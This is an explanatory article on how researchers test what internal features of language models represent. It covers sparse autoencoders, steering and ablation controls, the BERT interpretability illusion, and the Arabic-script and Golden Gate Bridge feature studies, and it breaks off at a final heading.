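# How to test what a feature inside a language model does

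## What a feature is and what it means to say what it does

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Training sets its parameters, often billions of them, and no engineer decides what any single one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of such a network do. In much of this work, a researcher picks an internal quantity, observes how it varies from text to text, and gives it a description, such as "French text" or "names of cities". An internal quantity described this way is a *feature*, and the description is its *label*. Labels are easy to propose, and language models now write them in bulk, but they are harder to check, partly because "this feature does X" can mean several things, each of which needs its own test.

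### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it in their survey of the field,

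$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. This running total is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds to it, and at the end the model converts it into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary.

The numbers that these parts take on for a particular input are the model's *activations*. The activations at one place in the network form a vector $h$, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. For a direction $v$ of length one in that space, the product $v^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$.

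A *neuron* is one hidden unit of the model itself, usually one coordinate inside an MLP. Individual coordinates matter there because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero). The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get exactly the same model. Some authors therefore use "neuron" only for MLP units, but others often use it for a coordinate of a layer's output vector too.

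### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Labelling neurons is difficult because some have more than one function. A neuron or other feature with a single meaning is *monosemantic*; one with several unrelated meanings is *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an accurate label would have to list all four.

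The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers still dispute whether this is what makes neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in small networks. They trained a network to store five input quantities of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the two members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

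When directions overlap, the presence of one quantity makes its neighbours look slightly present too. This interference matters little if the quantities are rarely present together, and a nonlinearity can filter out some of it. Although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. On this picture, a neuron is an axis that cuts across many concept directions, so the directions are what to look for.

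A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first while leaving the first unchanged. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write its two halves in essentially this form:

$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(h), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f .$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, one per SAE feature. Each feature $f$ also has a fixed vector $d_f$, called its *decoder direction*. The decoder multiplies each $d_f$ by the feature's current value $z_f$, then adds the results and a constant $b$ to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues rewrite the activations of 512 neurons as 4,096 features.

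With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write $h$ as such a sum, most of them meaningless. Training narrows the choice by minimising

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f |z_f| .$$

The squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum multiplied by $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, which keeps a feature active only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. As a result, most values are exactly zero on any one token, and the reconstruction uses only a few features. Counting active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow. Using the sum instead also lowers the values of features that are clearly present. Newer designs avoid this by learning a threshold for each feature or by keeping only the $k$ largest values.

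*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that an SAE feature, unlike a neuron, is part of a learned approximation of the model rather than the model itself. The SAE's training objective also doesn't include the model's output, so an SAE could in principle learn regularities in the text that the model never uses.

### What switches it on, and what it changes

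"What does this feature do?" can be a question about input (which texts the feature is active on) or output (what the model would compute differently if the feature's value were different). The two answers can differ, but Bricken and colleagues argue that in a good decomposition, both questions should have intelligible answers that agree. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores feature descriptions separately on each question, and criticizes the common method of writing labels, which uses only the texts where a feature is most active.

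Sometimes a feature has no single effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) contrast a feature tied to the concept of Paris, which one might expect to change the output in a similar way wherever it appears, with a feature that takes part in copying. The copying feature may have a clear condition for being active, but its effect depends on what there is to copy. When they removed the same features in different contexts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the resulting changes in the logits seldom lined up along one direction. The direction varied most for features involved in copying and rule-following.

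### Correlation, steering and suppression

The cheapest test compares a feature's activity with text in which someone, or some program, has marked where the concept occurs. Write $C$ for "the concept is present at this token". Then

$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid z_f > 0), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(z_f > 0 \mid C).$$

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians call these precision and recall; in medicine "specificity" means something else.) Suppose 1,000 tokens in a corpus are French, and a feature is active on 100 tokens, 95 of them French. Its specificity is 0.95 and its sensitivity is 0.095. A researcher who reads only the passages where the feature is active, which is the usual way to label a feature, sees almost pure French and gets no sign that the feature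 is inactive on the other 905 French tokens.

Such features are not rare. Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activate a given feature, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human raters found most of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. The true share might well be higher, because the researchers had first filtered out about four fifths of their sample, which they say may favour simpler features.

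*Steering* tests the output side. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d,$$

and compares the text that comes out with the unedited version. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output somehow, so a careful experiment repeats the edit along a random direction of equal size, the *random-direction control*. Tan and colleagues used one in a benchmark where AI agents searched 131,072 SAE features for the best match to a given concept. The agents were nearly as good as human experts at finding features that separate the concept from other text (the best scored 92.9 out of 100, against 98.9 for the experts' choices). On steering, the best agent reached 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. Picking features by when they are active does not reliably pick the ones that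 push the output.

*Suppression* goes the other way and asks what the model loses without the feature. For an SAE feature the simplest version sets $z_f$ to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution:

$$h \leftarrow h - z_f d_f .$$

A gentler variant substitutes the feature's average value for zero. Hoang and colleagues instead run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, with and without the feature, so that reconstruction error affects both runs alike. For a direction $v$ that comes from somewhere other than an SAE, one can *project it out*,

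$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v,$$

after which the vector has no component along $v$ at all.

Suppressing information inside a model can show whether the model uses it, which correlation alone cannot. In an early experiment, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in hidden words. They trained simple classifiers to identify grammatical properties from BERT's final-layer activations, then removed one direction after another from the activations until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Before the removal, the classifiers could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for that guess. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut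 it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Both kinds of information were present in the final layer, but only part of speech mattered to the prediction at that layer, though BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The same experiment shows why the control is needed. Erasing the labels for grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 directions, which lowered accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12%.

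One further kind of edit, *interchange*, replaces a feature's value on one input with its value on a matched input.

### Four claims of rising strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four things that people may mean when they say that a feature is responsible for some behaviour:

- Association: the feature tracks the concept.
- Control: editing the feature changes the behaviour.
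- Sufficiency: the values the feature takes on ordinary inputs, its *natural range*, are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on the feature.

Che and Li also include sufficiency and use a numerical strength, which they measure with natural values only. An example from outside AI shows why natural values matter. Suppose the lights in an office dim slightly at six, just as everyone goes home. This is association. Cutting the power at noon empties the room, which is control. But dimming the lights at noon by the usual evening amount makes nobody leave, and everyone still leaves at six if the lights stay bright, because they are going by the clock.

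The step from association to control already fails in general, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove it with a short construction. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns activations into an output, and let $x_1$ be an activation vector from ordinary text. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between activations that ordinary text produces, and define $F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$. On ordinary text $F$ and $F'$ agree exactly, so every correlation anyone could compute is the same for both. Now add an edit $\Delta$ to the activations. The two outputs differ by $\zeta^\top \Delta$, which can be any number, positive or negative, as soon as the edit leaves the directions along which ordinary text varies. Observation alone therefore cannot settle how large an edit's effect will be, or even its sign.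 (Someone with access to the model's internals can compute gradients, which do carry this information.)

In practice, there is a wide gap between how important a feature looks from observation and what suppressing it does. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked features by an observational importance score and set them to zero one at a time. Suppressing the top feature barely changed the probability, while suppressing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall results also show the gap. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from a linear fit to observed activity got the direction of a suppression's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from gradients.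 The linear fit probably did worse than chance in part because some features were active only at earlier tokens, which it did not cover, so it predicted no change for them.

A feature can also control a behavior without being strictly necessary for it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a "language direction" to the activations reliably switches the language a model writes in, across several model families, but removing that direction does not completely erase the model's language identity. Some of the information is evidently elsewhere in the model, which is called *redundancy*. Che and Li note that a model may use a feature and still behave normally without it, because other components carry the same information. If suppressing a feature doesn't change the model's behavior, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

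In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that researchers in the field often describe correlational results in causal language. They borrow a rule from causal inference that evidence of one kind does not justify claims of a stronger kind. For example, if an edit makes a model refuse requests, researchers can conclude that the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

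Neuroscientists faced the same problem much earlier, using lesions instead of edits. After surgeons removed most of the hippocampus of the patient known as H.M., he was severely impaired at forming new memories, and researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes causal evidence as the main strength of this approach, but rival explanations, such as damage from before the lesion, are hard to exclude. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a system whose workings are fully known, a simulated processor from an early games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three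 games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, so it would be naive to call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

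## A BERT neuron that changed its meaning with the corpus

The quickest way to label a neuron is to run many sentences through the model, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top of the list. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can mislead. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron in the same model began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

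Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated. The researchers call this an *interpretability illusion*, so they recommend testing any such label on several bodies of text.

BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final-layer vector at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a "neuron". They computed the vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia samples, and 198,085 sentences from novels.

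### Random directions did as well as neurons

People can find a theme in almost any ten sentences, so the study included a blind comparison. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they noticed. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some contained ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had chosen it.

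| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators were not imagining most of the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were about as strong. On average, 6.9 of the ten sentences fitted the pattern for random directions, against 6.8 for neurons. A random direction mixes all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses it as a unit. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that BERT uses a neuron as a unit either. This result is less surprising for a layer's output vector, whose axes have no obvious special role, than it would be for neurons inside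 an MLP, which the study did not test.

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average is rough because it is apparently based on fewer than 25 different neurons, as the counts for the separate corpora, between five and eight neurons each, add up to 25.

### Why the lists are coherent but disagree

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, given only its vector. The Quora questions furthest along a direction are therefore in a different region from the novel sentences furthest along it, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to be about the same thing.

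That explains the disagreement but not the coherence, which the researchers attribute mainly to the local structure of the space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. If so, the top ten sentences should resemble each other about as much as close neighbours do. The researchers measured the overlap between the two distributions of similarity and got 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically clear overall, but not in either Wikipedia corpus alone. Both values are also close to zero on a measure that can reach one, so they only weakly support the conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local structure.

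The remaining cause is the annotators themselves. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Unusual sentences also took up a large share of the lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

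BERT may still have directions with a stable meaning, and the study distinguishes three ways in which it could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more and more common, wherever one starts.
- A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction too, but it works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Mathematical sentences sit together in a cluster, and that is all.

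To look for the first two, the researchers used individual words to stand for concepts. They divided sentences into fifths by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. They looked for trends, meaning counts that rose or fell at every step from the first fifth to the last. Five numbers in random order do this 1.7% of the time. In any one corpus, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs had a trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four corpora, and only 1.6% had one in the same direction in all four. If the trends in the four corpora were independent, that 1.6% would have been about 0.06%. So some directions carry over between corpora, but most of the trends in a single corpus do not. The tokens that most often had a trend were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which suggests that the global directions have more to do with grammar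 and style than with topics.

One response is to use a mixed corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work may avoid the illusion for this reason. They took their examples from the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, books and academic papers, and every set of top examples came from at least two of its parts. They also chose neurons whose output weights match one token, and those weights don't change with the text. They concede that they studied only the top activations.

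Mixing corpora gives less protection than it seems to. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest activations between pairs of corpora, and in 62% of cases the two ranges did not overlap. In those cases, a top-ten list drawn from both corpora combined would contain only examples from the corpus with the higher range.

### One side of a label

Even on a single corpus, a list of top examples can test only a label's specificity, not its sensitivity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the consequences using a framework in which a test of a label starts from two lists, each with one entry per input. The list $a$ holds the feature's activations, and $c$ records whether the concept is present, as judged by human raters, an existing dataset or another model. The score is a function $s(a, c)$. The methods of 19 earlier studies fit this form,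 but differ in the function, the source of $c$, the size of an input (a token or a whole text, for example) and the dataset.

Their example is a neuron that is active on pets. The dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. *Intersection over union* is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Four candidate labels score as follows.

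| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the right label is "pet", testing specificity cannot rule out "animal", so someone who reads only top examples will tend to accept labels that are too broad. Testing sensitivity cannot rule out labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" or "cat". (The paper calls specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", the reverse of the more common usage, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

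Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scoring methods. Both start with a correct label and spoil $c$. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes half of the places where the concept is marked as present, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* randomly marks as many new places as were already marked, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound method should give the spoiled version a lower score. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 on over 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations of neurons that match a concept perfectly.

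Specificity passed the missing labels test but failed the extra labels test. Its score fell for none of the neurons, because marking more places as "concept present" can only raise it. Sensitivity had the opposite problem, and its score fell for only 46% of real neurons when labels were missing. Five of the 18 methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (an average of specificity and sensitivity that is low if either is low), intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The researchers present the tests as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method is good.

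Most of the failures involve rare concepts. For example, correlation passes when computed on all the data, but some studies save money by computing it on a sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones, and that version failed the extra labels test. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, the test wrongly labels about one more input in a thousand as containing it, and a sample of 25 random inputs will usually include none of the mislabeled ones.

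### The same feature on two corpora

Rarity causes another problem when the corpus changes. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of Arabic tokens and 0.1% of other tokens. If 5% of a million tokens are Arabic, the feature is active on 45,000 Arabic tokens and 950 others, so its specificity is 0.98. If only 0.01% are Arabic, it is active on 90 Arabic tokens and about 1,000 others, so its specificity is 0.08. The feature is the same in both corpora, but a researcher who samples its activations from the second will see about eleven non-Arabic tokens for every Arabic one, and may well conclude that the feature has no single meaning.

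In general, with sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ (how often the feature is active when the concept is absent) and base rate $b$ (how common the concept is),

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} .$$

The methods that pass the sanity checks have the same problem. If we treat the feature as either on or off, intersection over union drops from 0.88 on the first corpus to 0.08 on the second, and correlation drops from 0.94 to 0.27. Both are reasonable measures of how well a label fits a feature's activity on a given corpus, but a drop between corpora doesn't show that the feature behaves differently. A test on equal numbers of Arabic and other tokens gives a misleadingly high specificity of 0.999, because it sets the base rate to one half.

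A cross-corpus test therefore has to report sensitivity, false-positive rate and base rate separately for each corpus. Readers can then calculate the specificity on any other mixture. A change in sensitivity or false-positive rate is evidence that the feature responds differently to the new text, while a change in specificity alone may only mean that the concept is rarer. The text without the concept also varies between corpora. It could be English fiction in one and Persian, which shares most of its letters with Arabic, in another, so it is safer to report the false-positive rate for different kinds of text than as one average.

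Measuring sensitivity for a rare concept requires searching for examples of it. A random sample of 320,000 tokens from the second corpus would contain about 32 Arabic ones, too few for a good estimate. It is better to collect several thousand Arabic tokens to estimate sensitivity and use ordinary text for the other two numbers.

The test also has to cover the whole range of activation. Ten sentences are 0.006% of the Quora corpus, and a pattern found in them may not hold at the neuron's moderate values. For an SAE feature, one can report the rates at several thresholds. A BERT neuron takes positive and negative values and has no natural "off", so one can instead report how common the concept is in each band of values, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with tokens.

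By this standard, the top-ten lists for neuron 221 show that a label taken from one corpus fails on another, but they don't show that the neuron itself acts differently. A neuron that responded the same way everywhere, most strongly to questions about songs and less to dates, would also give different lists on Quora and Wikipedia, because Wikipedia passages rarely contain questions about songs. The token trends are better evidence because they compare a neuron's high and low values within each corpus.

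### Labels of SAE features on new text

SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons, so their labels might carry over better. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with translations, which change the language but keep the meaning, so the base rate of the concept stays the same. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one alphabet to the other letter by letter without losing anything. The features came from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne kept features whose labels were about content and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, then counted how often they were inactive on other versions.

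| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "political leaders", for instance, was active on a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu in three of the four forms, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The features were selected for being active on English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. This selection does not exaggerate the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, and at layer 53 features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that features work worst on forms that are rare in training data, which fits the order of the rows but has not been tested. The model may not have lost the concept, since a more general feature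 may be active in place of the missing one.

The corpus can affect which feature a researcher picks. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked in Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. They chose the features that did best on a standard reading-comprehension dataset, with about 80% accuracy. Several of these also did well on equations with undefined variables, but few did well on questions about celebrities, and they did badly on yes/no questions. An earlier layer had good features for all three kinds of question, but they were not the ones chosen on the reading-comprehension dataset. Each of these features looks more like a detector of one dataset's unanswerable questions than of unanswerability in general, much like a dataset-level concept in BERT. Ordinary linear classifiers trained on the model's activations also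 transferred unevenly, so the problem is not limited to SAEs.

Often the label is too broad, an error that top examples make hard to notice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Tian and colleagues met a similar problem when they had a language model imitate a feature's activating examples. Adding an automatically written label to the instructions made the imitations less likely to activate the feature. Based on reading samples, they attribute this to labels that are too general.

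Some of the variation between corpora, however, comes from the scoring. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model label and score the same SAE features on the Pile, on another web collection called C4, on Wikipedia and on computer code. They calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features (1 would mean all of it). Across two models and four scoring methods, the result ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. When they kept the corpus the same and only redrew the example sentences, the result was no better, ranging from −0.08 to 0.35. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A comparison of corpora therefore needs several draws from each, to show how much scores vary when the corpus stays the same. The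 study wrote new labels for every corpus, so it doesn't test whether a label written for one corpus still holds on another.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text unlike what the model knows learn features that depend more on the random starting point and are less robust across datasets. A label can therefore depend on the text used to train the SAE, to write the label and to score it, and testing on a new corpus usually changes only the scoring text.

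Nearly all the corpora in these studies consist of ordinary prose or code. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts lay behind recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret, and listed others to try: strings of random words, invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts that developers write to set a model's behaviour, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. Unexpected behaviour is more likely on such texts, and the prospect of explaining it motivated much of this research.

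## The Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge features

A feature's label can pass one test and fail another, so the most convincing early work ran several tests on a single feature. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues did so for a feature they labelled "Arabic script" in a very small language model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) made a similar but looser case for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One of these, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, became famous. Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effects in an open model, but have also found many features that behave much less well than these examples.

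### Five claims about Arabic script

The small model had only one transformer layer, and the SAE rewrote the activations of that layer's MLP. Bricken and colleagues set out to show five things about the feature:

- It has high specificity for Arabic script.
- It has high sensitivity to Arabic script.
- It changes the model's output in the way the label suggests.
- No single neuron does the same thing.
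- A similar feature turns up in a different model.

The label refers to a script and not a language, since the feature is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu alike. This makes it easy to check, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own. For a piece of text $s$, the researchers estimated

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

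which is positive when the text is more probable in Arabic-script writing than in the training data as a whole. A program can compute this score for millions of tokens without anyone having to judge them.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its value was above 5. Because Arabic is so rare in the data, even a 25% share means that the weakest activations were about 250 times as likely on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one.

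The feature is inactive on some Arabic text. In the researchers' random examples, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic-specific feature was active in exactly those places. Other gaps occur because the model often splits one Arabic character into two tokens. The main feature is active only on the second token, and a different feature is active on the first. At least four features together represent Arabic script, so the label is a little too broad for any one of them.

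Bricken and colleagues combine specificity and sensitivity in one number, a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the score over 40 million tokens. For two rare events, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, which would put the sensitivity at about two thirds. This estimate is rough because the feature's values are graded, not simply on or off. The researchers considered specificity more important for ruling out polysemanticity. Errors in the score can also lower the correlation. For a feature labelled "DNA", most of the disagreements they examined were real DNA sequences that the score had missed, for example because of a space.

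A feature's effects on the model's output are an independent check on its label, because the SAE is not trained on that output. In a one-layer model, they are also easy to calculate. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the weights between the MLP and the output gives approximately how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. For the Arabic-script feature, this was close to zero for most of the vocabulary. A small, separate group of tokens had much higher values, mainly Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them.

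Such weights could exaggerate the feature's effect, for instance if it were active only where other features had already made Arabic very improbable. The researchers therefore suppressed the feature at every token of some real texts. Arabic tokens became less probable, and the only tokens that became more probable were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and let it continue while they held the feature at its highest observed value. The text it produced matched the feature's label.

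To check whether the SAE had just rediscovered a neuron, *Towards Monosemanticity* searched for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples. It found only one, which had a single Arabic example and 18 in English. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. Reading each neuron's top examples would not have revealed the feature.

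To test the last claim, they trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the feature whose activity best matched the original's. The closest match had a correlation of 0.91 and was, if anything, more specific than the original at weak activations. Features for DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of encoding data as text) also had counterparts, with correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85.

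Matches like these show only that a few distinctive features of a dictionary can be found again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. On reconstruction and several other tests, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens already matched much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million. But individual features became reliably reproducible only with more data. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual measures even if another training run would have produced a different set of features.

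These results are strong evidence that the Arabic feature tracks its concept and controls the output. The suppression test is also some evidence that the model uses the feature, because it removed values the feature had on real Arabic text. It is less clear how far the results carry over to other features and models. The researchers picked features that a simple program could check, and say that a feature for fantasy games, for example, would have been much harder. And in a one-layer model, little more than a nearly linear step separates the feature from the output, so the feature's effect can't vary much with context.

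One of the researchers also scored a broader sample of 162 features and neurons by hand, at various activation strengths, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The features fitted their labels less well at weaker activations.

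### The Golden Gate Bridge

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The bridge feature comes from the largest. No block of Unicode characters marks out passages about a bridge, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a four-point scale:

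| Grade | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text where the feature is active |
| 2 | Loosely related to that text, or related to something near it |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might represent the model's confidence or how central an example is. They also say the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong.

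For the bridge feature, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tried to establish only two of the five claims made about the Arabic feature: specificity and an effect on behaviour. Measuring sensitivity would have required an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, which the researchers found hard to produce. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. These results suggest that the feature does not respond only to the English words "Golden Gate", for which the SAE has a separate feature.

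To test how the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects behaviour, the researchers *clamped* it, or held it at a fixed value whatever the input. When they clamped it at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For the Arabic-script feature, clamping at the highest observed value had been enough to change Claude's behaviour. Ten times the maximum is far outside the range the model produces by itself, so the result shows that the feature can control Claude's behaviour but doesn't show how Claude uses it on ordinary text.

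### An error in the code

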